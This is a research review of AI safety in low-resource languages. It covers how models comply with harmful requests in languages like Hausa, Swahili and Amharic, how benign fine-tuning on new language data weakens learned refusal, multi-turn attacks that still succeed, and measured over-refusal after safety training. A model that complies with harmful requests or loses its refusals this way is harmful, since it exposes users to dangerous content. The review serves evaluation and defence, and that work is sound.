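The scoring guide for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, separates "demonstrated safety handling", in which the model recognises the problem and refuses or redirects, from "incidental non-assistance", in which it merely fails to answer. Only the first counts as safe. A failure to understand can also be mistaken for safety outside language tests. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which covers models that process sound and images, recommends checking whether a model has understood a request before scoring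 its safety.

A model that understands a harmful request can fail to refuse it and still give a harmless answer because it writes the language poorly. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave four small open models harmful requests in English and told them to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Of the answers that were not harmful, an automated check classed 40.0% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or wrote something generic, mistaken or incoherent. The requests were in English, so low q explains these failures better than low u. The failures occurred even though Chinese and Hindi both have a large web presence.

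### GPT-4 and Llama 2

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured relevance and harm separately. They translated harmful English requests by machine, gave them to a model, translated the answers back and had GPT-4 sort them into three classes. An answer was "irrelevant" if it was nonsense or missed the point, "harmless" if the model recognised the request and refused, and "harmful" if it engaged with the request and produced harmful content. From these counts they calculated two rates:

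following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

harmful rate = harmful / (harmless + harmful)

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so multiplying it by the following rate gives the share of all requests that received a harmful answer. The following rate roughly corresponds to u, and the harmful rate roughly corresponds to c with some of q mixed in. The last column below is calculated from the published rates, and the GPT-4 rows are averages over the languages in the paper's table.

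| Model | Languages | Following rate | Harmful rate | Harmful answers per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 high-resource | 99.6% | 0.8% | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 9 low-resource | 74.1% | 30.0% | 22 |
| Llama 2, base | 5 high-resource | 33.0% | 77.4% | 26 |
| Llama 2, chat | 5 high-resource | 90.8% | 35.6% | 32 |
| Llama 2, base | 5 low-resource | 24.8% | 80.4% | 20 |
| Llama 2, chat | 5 low-resource | 36.8% | 57.0% | 21 |

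GPT-4 misunderstood about a quarter of the low-resource requests and gave harmful answers to about 30% of the rest, or 22 per 100 requests overall. If a later version understood nearly all the requests and still gave harmful answers to 30% of them, the total would rise to 30 per 100. If its harmful rate instead fell to the level in high-resource languages, the total would drop to about 1 per 100. The old result can't be used to predict which of these would happen.

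Llama 2 is a real case in which harmful answers increased even though the model refused more. Meta's safety training cut the harmful rate in high-resource languages by more than half. But the chat model also gave relevant answers almost three times as often as the base model, so harmful answers rose from 26 to 32 per 100. In low-resource languages, both rates changed less and the number of harmful answers stayed about the same. These changes came from training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, not from deliberately teaching it more of any language.

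Shen and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of new language data with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further trained on multilingual text. After the same safety fine-tuning, ALMA did slightly better than Llama 2 in low-resource languages. Its harmful rate was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2, and its following rate was 29.8%, compared with 28.2%. Both changes are progress, as Shen and colleagues say, but together they left the number of harmful answers about the same, at roughly 20 per 100 requests for each model.

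The translation software may have garbled some requests and answers, and the researchers could not afford a high-quality human check of GPT-4's labels. The Llama 2 figures are also approximate because they are products of averages.

### Small and large models

The comparison by Nawal and colleagues covers newer models and lets us see how harm varies with ability. In their main test, a user makes a harmful request and gives the address of a web page. The model decides whether to fetch the page and, after reading it, writes an answer. The researchers kept the pages in English and varied only the language of the request. They used 296 harmful requests, and every page offered direct help.

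The table gives averages for four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1). The lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The last column is the product of the two rates for each model and language, then averaged.

| Models | Language of request | Fetched the page | Harmful share of answers after fetching | Harmful answers per 100 requests |
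|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | English | 61.7% | 64.3% | 39 |
| Small open | Lower-resource | 92.1% | 52.7% | 48 |
| Commercial | English | 39.1% | 46.5% | 18 |
| Commercial | Lower-resource | 70.9% | 60.7% | 43 |

Once they had fetched the page, the small models gave harmful answers less often in lower-resource languages than in English, while the commercial models gave them more often. Nawal and colleagues found that the small models' rate fell mainly because they failed to understand some requests. The commercial models refused less often outside English. The three-factor calculation predicts this pattern when a model is highly able in a language but refuses less reliably in it.

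The results also show that the calculation cannot safely assume misunderstood requests cause no harm when a model can use tools. The small models fetched the page far more often in the lower-resource languages, so they produced more harmful answers in total. A model does not need to understand a request in Igbo to fetch an English page and pass on what it contains.

The Swahili safety result for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the small models, could expire quickly. In Swahili, the model fetched the page for 98.0% of requests and gave harmful answers in 10.8% of those cases, compared with 40.0% in English. If a successor learned enough Swahili to match the English figure and fetched pages as often, harmful answers would rise from about 11 to 39 per 100 requests.

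That is a projection, because Nawal and colleagues compared different models at one time and did not follow any model as it learned a language. The commercial models' results also varied by language. Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched every page when asked in Lao or Haitian Creole, but it gave harmful answers less often than in English.

### Does refusal carry over from English?

When a model learns a new language, harm can rise or fall, depending largely on whether the model's learned refusals in English also occur in the new language. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, attributes failures in such languages to refusal behavior tied to English wording. Two studies have looked for evidence inside the models.

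*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoDNA, a dataset of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English requests, then rewrote each one to fit local culture, so every request has a literal and a localised version.

As a model reads a request, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful English requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference. They call this difference the English refusal direction, r(English). They calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English one it contained:

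retained share = r(English) · r(Twi) / (r(English) · r(English))

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The share is 100% if the Twi and English differences are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions.

The published table covers three models (Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5) and four languages. For literal translations, the retained share was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Localising the requests changed the share by at most about 3 percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural references cannot be the main reason for the weak signal.

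The researchers also calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. The average probability was about 1% overall and about 4% in Hausa. These figures omit refusals that were worded differently or written in an unexpected language, but they are another reason to doubt the perfect score that Lemofouet and colleagues' judge gave Qwen's answers in Hausa.

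*Low-Resource Safety Failures* points to a different conclusion. The models it tested often failed to refuse harmful requests although their internal numbers still distinguished these from harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto used ten high-resource languages to derive a direction in those numbers, which gave every request a harmfulness score. They then calculated the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one in the same language, which is 50% for a useless score. The probability was above 85% in most of the 23 languages they tested and well above chance in the rest.

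The two findings are partly compatible. Aziz and colleagues found that scores for harmful requests are lower in low-resource languages, so harmful Swahili requests can outscore harmless ones fairly reliably and still fall short of the level at which the model usually refuses. But Oppong and colleagues' result for Amharic in Llama is negative, which means that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on the English direction. The studies used different requests, directions and model layers, any of which could explain the conflict. Llama's tokenizer may also matter, because tokenizers break Amharic into so many pieces that Oppong and colleagues expect some distortion in their measurements.

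Both studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. If Aziz and colleagues are right, new text in a language could strengthen a signal that already exists, and refusal would improve as the model understands the language better. If the signal is largely missing, as Oppong and colleagues argue, a model could become fluent in Twi long before it refuses reliably in that language.

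### Separating poor grammar from poor safety

An evaluator can take the quality of a model's writing out of the test by having it choose between two prepared answers. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something dangerous. They tested six models in 38 languages. For each prompt they wrote one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses, and calculated the average log-probability the model gave to the N tokens of each answer:

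score = (1/N) · Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer scores higher. Shah and colleagues divided the languages into three groups. The low-resource group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, which have more text than most languages discussed here. The "zero-shot" group has five languages that are almost absent from instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

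| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The method removes q from the comparison, because the model writes nothing, but it doesn't remove u. A model that understands neither the prompt nor the answers still has to prefer one answer, and if nothing in the wording favours either, it will pick the agreeing one about half the time. Many of the zero-shot rates are close to 50%. Qwen's rate of 45.2%, for example, is what we would expect if it understood a fifth of the prompts, was as sycophantic on those as it is in high-resource languages, and guessed on the rest.

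Guessing cannot explain all the results, because in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics such as illegal activities. The models may have favoured agreement itself, or the translated answers may have differed in some other way that made the agreeing one more probable.

Shah and colleagues also found that the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was almost as large on neutral topics as on dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 percentage points for Qwen). They conclude that safety training offers no extra protection where it matters most. But a model that didn't understand the prompts would produce the same pattern, because it couldn't tell dangerous topics from neutral ones.

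Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, provides the clearest evidence that good behaviour can spread to a language as a model understands it better. It was no more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which includes several Indian languages, than in the high-resource group. Its sycophancy rate nearly tripled in the zero-shot languages. Shah and colleagues credit its tokenizer and training data, but comparing finished models cannot separate their effects from those of other differences between the models.

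### Languages with similar amounts of text

An evaluator can't test one low-resource language and apply the result to others, because safety depends on more than how much text a language has. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found differences between languages that the amount of text alone can't explain. Its benchmark has 45,000 items in 12 languages, some translated or adapted from English and some collected in the language itself. Its vulnerability score combines how badly a model recognises harmful prompts with how often it responds unsafely, and higher scores are worse.

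| Model | English | Arabic (medium) | Korean (medium) | Hungarian (medium) | Bengali (low) | Malay (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 33.2 | 31.0 | 34.3 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 18.9 | 28.2 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 7.0 | 20.1 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 26.6 |

Ning and colleagues classify both Bengali and Malay as low-resource, but Llama scored 14 points worse in Bengali than in Malay, while Claude did slightly better in Bengali. Qwen did better in both than in English. Some of the variation may come from the test items, which are not the same in every language. But harder items in Bengali would tend to hurt all the models' results, so they could not by themselves explain why Llama did worse in Bengali than in Malay and Claude did better.

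A model with a low score can also handle harmless prompts badly. Claude did well in Arabic and Thai, but it wrongly flagged or refused harmless prompts at a high rate. The score also mixes recognition with behaviour, so it does not show which of u, c and q differs between Bengali and Malay.

### Successive versions of a model

The best way to test whether safety results expire would be to give each new version of a model the same harmful requests in the same low-resource languages and score the responses with the same judge. No such series of tests seems to have been published, although similar series exist for translation.

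*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It gives older and newer models the same prompts in English and three other languages, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Averaged over the four languages, GPT-4o scored 0.57 out of 1 for safety, and GPT-5.5, released almost two years later, scored 1.00. Over the same period, the M-GATE translation scores of OpenAI's models rose sharply in low-resource languages. OpenAI evidently made its models safer while their language skills improved, so a model that learns a language better does not necessarily become more harmful. But an average over four languages is weak evidence about Tigrinya, where translation improved most.

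*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 at different stages of training, using 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The base model gave harmful answers to 8.9% of the English prompts and 3.5% of those in three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. More than half of its replies ran on until they hit the length limit, so the low rates are probably due largely to its inability to hold a conversation. In the instruction-tuned version, the English rate fell to 1.6%, while the low-resource rate rose to 4.3%. The rise was only about eight answers out of 945 and could be chance, but the training that made the model much safer in English had no visible benefit in these languages. Further safety fine-tuning with examples in many languages cut the low-resource rate to 1.6%.

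## Does training on new language data weaken a model's safeguards?

Training a model on harmless text in a new language can make it more likely to answer harmful requests, although some models become less likely to. The previous section mostly compared different models, which differ in many ways besides language. To isolate the effect of new language data, researchers must give one model the same harmful requests before and after training. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models and nine languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*.

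### The same examples in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 everyday requests and answers in English, and checked that none involved anything harmful. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Native speakers read a tenth of each translation and found 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

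The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). The researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters W unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are two small matrices learned in training, r is their rank (which sets how many numbers they contain), and α/r sets the strength of the correction. The main experiments used a strong setting, α/r = 8, and one pass through the 1,000 examples. Each result is an average of three runs.

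To measure safety, the researchers used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. They tested each model in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers corrected the translated requests. Software translated the answers back into English, and a judge model decided whether the tested model had complied. The harmful response rate is the share of answers judged compliant, so it includes attempts to help that were useless. The back-translations were accurate for at least 91% of sampled answers in most languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog.

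### Effects on six small models

The paper gives exact compliance rates for the smallest model in each family:

| Model | Training language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Requests in training language, before | Requests in training language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
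| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The results for English requests are the easiest to interpret. Gemma already understood English, so better understanding can hardly explain why its compliance rose from 30.2% to 76.8% after Hindi training. Its refusals must have weakened. The rise in Portuguese is more ambiguous. In the previous section's three-factor calculation, the model may refuse less often, or it may understand more of the requests. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that better language skills could explain some of the increases outside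 English.

Most of Gemma's change had little to do with Hindi, because training on the English examples also raised compliance to 65.5%. With a gentler setting (α/r = 2), compliance with English requests rose to 44.1% after English training and 44.8% after Hindi training. The language did matter in Llama, where English training raised compliance by only 4 points, compared with 15 for Portuguese and 16 for Hindi.

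After training, Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also followed fewer harmless ones. This suggests that its abilities had declined in general, so the lower compliance doesn't mean that it became safer.

The larger models in each family changed less. Gemma 3 4B's compliance with harmful English requests barely changed after English training and generally fell after training in other languages. But its compliance with harmful requests in those other languages rose sharply, and the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. A developer who retested it only in English would have missed these increases. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, complied with more English requests after training in any of the nine languages.

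In a smaller experiment with English and Hindi data, Llama 3.1 8B also complied with more English requests after training, while the 8B and 14B Qwen models complied with fewer. Whether compliance rises or falls seems to depend more on model family than on size, although compliance with English requests rose in one Gemma model and fell in the other.

### Does the training language predict the damage?

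The amount of text available in the training language does not reliably predict how much a model's safety will change. Hawkins and colleagues ranked the nine languages by the classes of Joshi and colleagues and tested whether this ranking correlated with the change in compliance. For requests in the training language, they found significant correlations in two of the six models, Llama 3.2 1B (0.84) and Gemma 3 1B (0.70), with compliance rising more in languages with more text. For English requests they found none. With twelve tests of only nine languages each, the weaker of the two significant results could well be due to chance.

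They also report that, in two thirds of cases, training in another language raised compliance in that language by a larger factor than English training raised it in English. This is partly because compliance started lower in the other languages. Gemma 3 1B's compliance grew by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi and 2.2 in English, but the rise was 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English.

The experiment cannot show how Hindi training affects a model's safety in Spanish, because each model received requests only in English and its own training language. It also provides little evidence about the languages with the least text. Irish, in class 2, had the least text of the nine languages and the worst translations. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites research in which harmless fine-tuning to teach a model a low-resource language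 also weakened refusal.

Ability scores also do not indicate whether a model's safeguards have weakened. Compliance with harmful requests rose in both Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, but scores on a short version of MMLU rose in Gemma and fell in Llama.

### Interference with learned refusal

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites part of what the model learned in safety training. Harmless examples pair requests with helpful answers, and nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Refusal depends on many of the same parameters as other behaviour, so a change that improves Hindi answers can also affect refusal. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, which can also cause a model to lose ability in its earlier languages.

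If this is right, harmless training on other subjects should also weaken safeguards, and it does. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a version of Llama 3 8B on 7,473 school mathematics problems cut its refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2%. In a version with a different kind of safety training, designed to last longer, the rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. The form of the examples may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics weakened safeguards the most.

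How a model learned to refuse also affects how much of that behavior it loses in later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment with two copies of Pythia 1B, a small research model. Near the end of initial training, one copy received 500 million tokens of safety-related text and the other received the same amount of ordinary web text. After identical instruction training, they refused at similar rates, but the copy with the safety text lost less of its refusal behavior in the next stage of training. Two models with the same published refusal rate may therefore lose different amounts of refusal behavior when trained on new language data.

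Hawkins and colleagues looked for the interference inside their models by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the difference between a model's internal numbers for harmful and harmless requests. This is the same difference that Oppong and colleagues used, here taken at a layer about four fifths of the way through the model. If refusal weakens because this difference moves, the models in which it moved furthest should have changed their behaviour most, but the results do not fit that prediction. In five of the six models, English training moved the difference furthest but often changed compliance least. In both Llama models, the smallest movements accompanied the largest increases in compliance, while in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B the smallest movements accompanied more refusal. Gemma 3 1B, whose compliance rose most, showed no consistent relationship.

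These are correlations across a few training languages. A stronger test would restore the original difference inside a fine-tuned model and check whether its refusals return. For now, there is much stronger evidence that training on harmless data weakens refusal than there is for how it does so.

Training on new language data can interfere only with refusals the model has already learned. If a model rarely refuses harmful requests in Twi, as the results of Oppong and colleagues suggest, new Twi text may do more harm by improving its answers to those requests than by weakening its safeguards.

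### Adding safety examples

Developers can try to repair an adapted model's safeguards with further safety training, and three studies report how well this works. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Sailor2 8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on 2,014 harmful requests with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used a model called SEA-Lion and focused on Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used English as a guide for improving safety in six other languages.

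| Study | Model | Language | Safety examples in this language? | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | Sailor2 8B | Formal Indonesian | Yes | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Azmi and colleagues | Sailor2 8B | Colloquial Indonesian | No | 32.8% | 5.8% |
| Azmi and colleagues | Sailor2 8B | Javanese | No | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Azmi and colleagues | Sailor2 8B | Sundanese | No | 35.6% | 9.0% |
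| Lim and colleagues | SEA-Lion v2.1 | Singlish | Yes | 50.5% | 8.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | Yes | 49.5% | 12.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | Yes | 37.8% | 10.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Bengali | Yes | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Swahili | Yes | 14.6% | 7.9% |

The rates are not comparable between studies, which used different requests and judges.

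Only the Indonesian study shows that safety training can carry over to languages without safety examples. Javanese and Sundanese are related to Indonesian and Sailor2 already supports them, so the result may not extend to an unrelated language that a model handles poorly. The test may also overstate the benefit of the training, because Azmi and colleagues drew the training and test requests from the same collection and used GPT-4o both to write the safe answers and to judge the results.

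Sailor2 remained about as useful as before: its scores on six Indonesian tests each changed by no more than a point. Its score on IndoMMLU, which uses exam questions, stayed at 66.3%. The researchers did not check whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests or whether it was still as useful in Javanese.

Lim and colleagues measured over-refusal, where a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. They first fine-tuned SEA-Lion on examples, then applied KTO, a method that learns from answers marked as good or bad. The model's refusal rate for toxic requests rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, while wrong refusals rose only from 0.2% to 1.0%. When they replaced KTO with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, wrong refusals reached 24.0%. The main reason was probably the data, because the DPO training included only toxic requests, and wrong refusals reached 30.6% when KTO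 used only those requests too.

The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. If the model also refused 99.6% of the toxic requests and gave toxic answers to 8.7%, at least 8.3% of its answers must have been counted as both refusals and toxic. The toxicity detector may have flagged refusals that repeated offensive words, in which case the true toxicity rate is lower.

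SEA-Lion's scores on general tests fell by about 3% on average. The share of toxic answers also fell on ToxiGen, an English test, from 19.5% to 5.9%. Singlish is close to English, so this improvement is weak evidence that the gains would extend to Malay or Tamil.

### The gap between safe and unsafe answers

Zhao and colleagues first measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. They scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, as Shah and colleagues did for sycophancy, and subtracted the unsafe answer's score from the safe one's to get the "reward gap". Llama's average gap in English was 1.58, which means the typical token in the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as the typical token in the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the typical safe token was only 5% more probable. The table gives each gap followed by the harmful response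 rate for 100 requests.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58 / 9% | 0.36 / 22% | 0.29 / 50% | 0.60 / 15% | 0.04 / 55% | 0.05 / 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.32 / 0% | 0.69 / 9% | 0.44 / 14% | 0.76 / 4% | 0.42 / 24% | 0.41 / 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.87 / 13% | 1.81 / 9% | 0.69 / 21% | 0.78 / 20% | 0.14 / 69% | 0.20 / 98% |

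Languages with larger gaps generally have lower harmful response rates, but Qwen has both a larger gap and a much higher harmful response rate in Swahili than in Bengali. As in the sycophancy tests, a small gap may mean that the model cannot read the language rather than that it has no preference for safety.

MPO trains the model to make its gap in each target language match the gap the original model had in English. It minimises

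loss = (β · gap in target language − original gap in English)² + (change in English representations)²

averaged over the training examples. The constant β scales the target-language gap. The last term penalises changes to how the model represents English text, which helps to protect its existing abilities. Zhao and colleagues used only 100 safety examples, translated by machine into each language.

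Averaged over six languages in MultiJail, a test of harmful requests, Llama's harmful response rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. Standard DPO on the same data lowered the average to 14.7% but barely helped in Swahili, where the rate went from 37.8% to 37.1%. Another method, CPO, raised the average to 44.2%. Training on safety examples can therefore also weaken a model's safeguards when the training method is poorly suited to them.

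Llama's usefulness barely changed. Across six languages other than English, its average score on a knowledge test fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, while its mathematics score rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. A model that refused everything would score badly on these tests, but they are not designed to measure over-refusal. All six languages had safety examples, so the results do not show whether MPO would help in a language without them.

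The MultiJail scoring also counts irrelevant answers as harmful, because only a meaningful refusal counts as safe. The Hausa test in the previous section did the opposite and counted incoherent answers as refusals. Some of the improvement in Bengali and Swahili may therefore come from the model learning to give a recognisable refusal where it previously produced nonsense.

### Merging with a safety-trained model

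Model merging can add a language without collecting new safety examples. Zamir and colleagues built a merged Chichewa model that scored well above Google's own version in that language. They also tested it for toxicity in English, using their version of ToxiGen, where higher scores are better. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 81.5, while the Chichewa model scored 42.5 before merging and 77.6 after.

Zamir and colleagues built the model with the low middle score from base Gemma, which had not had Google's instruction and safety training, so the score doesn't show that Chichewa text destroyed safeguards. Merging brought back most of the benefit of that training, at least in English. All three tests for bias and toxicity were in English, so the results don't show how safe the merged model is in Chichewa.

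### Open and closed models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Developers of closed frontier models can add text in a language, repeat the safety training and test the result before release. Outsiders see only the released model, so they can't tell whether the added text weakened its safeguards during development. OpenAI's newer models became safer over a period in which their translation improved, as the previous section described. Retraining may have repaired any damage from new language data, or there may have been little damage to repair.

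Closed models also differ in safety between languages. In tests by Azmi and colleagues, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of requests in formal Indonesian and 19.2% in Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra. These figures compare languages at one point in time, so they don't measure how adding Minangkabau text to the training data would affect safety.

### Models adapted by third parties

A developer's safety results for an open model apply only to the version tested. If someone else trains that model on new language data, the adapted model's safety is unknown until someone tests it, even if it keeps the original name and most of the original parameters.

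Regional models can be much less safe than the general models they are built on. In tests by Azmi and colleagues, SahabatAI, an Indonesian model built on Gemma 2 9B, gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of formal Indonesian requests, compared with 4.4% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. In colloquial Indonesian the rates were 19.8% and 4.8%. SEA-Lion, built on Llama 3 8B, refused 9.3% of toxic Singlish requests before Lim and colleagues repaired it, compared with 15.6% for Llama. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the regional text, because the instruction training also differed. Whatever the cause, Gemma's result would have been a poor guide to SahabatAI's safety for someone choosing a model to deploy.

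Fine-tuning a chat model may damage safeguards it already has. Developers usually add most safety training only to the chat version of a model, so anyone who starts from the base model, as Yu and colleagues did for AfriqueLLM, has to supply most of that training themselves.

In either case, a developer who trains a model on Hausa text needs to retest its safety in Hausa, English and any other language its users speak. Testing only in English would have missed Gemma 3 4B's fourfold rise in compliance in Portuguese, and testing only in Hindi would have made Llama 3.2 1B look safer even though its compliance in English rose by 16 points.

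## Which languages do safety tests cover, and can their scoring be trusted?

To retest an adapted model in Hausa, a developer needs harmful requests in Hausa and a reliable way to score the answers. Few languages have both. Most safety research is in English, many tests in other languages are translations, and the judge models that score the answers make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

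### Research on languages other than English

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that about ten times as many studied English as Chinese. Chinese text is plentiful, so a shortage of data cannot be the only reason for the gap.

A May 2025 count covered 20 widely multilingual models whose developers had published technical reports. Only five of the reports described any safety work in several languages. The count included none of today's leading models, so the share may have changed.

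Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on low-resource and multilingual safety in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. Their search of three databases returned about 1,500 records, or 1,300 without duplicates. A keyword filter cut these to 242, a Claude model selected 70, and the researchers kept 50. They conclude that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions. But their summaries of individual studies need checking. For example, they repeat the exaggerated 99% fall in toxicity from the abstract of Lim and colleagues' paper.

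### What a list of languages leaves out

A dataset that includes Hausa may contain very little of it, or cover only some kinds of harm. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets that include Hausa, Swahili or French, and assessed each language separately. They sorted the contents into six kinds of harm and checked whether the text was originally written in each language or translated into it.

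| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translations only | Original and translated |
| Extremism | None | Original, but only incitement | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted translations only | Original and translated |
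| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Original | Translated only |

None of the Hausa tests in the audit measures how a model answers a suicidal user. The audit omits at least one recent African dataset, AfriGuard, but it still shows that coverage depends on more than the amount of text in a language. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers collected posts during an election, while French has only translations.

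The datasets can also be smaller than they look. The paper on TukaBench, a safety test for African languages, describes 986 Hausa requests, but the public release has 300. The Hausa part of the LSR benchmark has 14 requests, all written by one person, and no other native speaker reviewed them. One Swahili collection has 101,014 posts, but it merges three older collections, and other datasets in the audit reuse the same posts. Good results on two datasets that share these posts are therefore not independent evidence of safety.

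Translation quality can vary within a single dataset. UbuntuGuard, a set of safety policies and conversations in ten African languages, used the same process for every language and set a minimum translation quality score of 70. The released dataset includes Swahili policies that scored 93.3 and Hausa policies that scored 66.4, below the minimum. The Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the software could translate Hausa but did badly on formal policy text. One native speaker per language checked 20 samples.

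Most tests in the audit also consist of single requests, which are no longer the main weakness of leading models. Onuoha and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated this kind of test on newer commercial models in 2026, single requests mostly failed, but attacks spread over several turns still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Within its six kinds of harm, the audit found only synthetic, machine-translated multi-turn conversations in Hausa or Swahili. A model could therefore pass most of the available Swahili tests and still be unsafe in a long conversation.

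### New African and Albanian datasets

GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, released the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* in July 2026. Its 4,216 tests come from more than 42,000 attacks on language models that participants submitted to a competition on the data science platform Zindi. The organisers removed near-duplicates, had several judge models score each attack on a 20-point scale, and kept those that reliably produced harmful behaviour.

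Eight languages account for 95% of the tests, led by Swahili (33%) and Hausa (22%). Amharic has only about 140 tests. With so few, a harmful response rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so an evaluator could detect only large changes in the Amharic rate.

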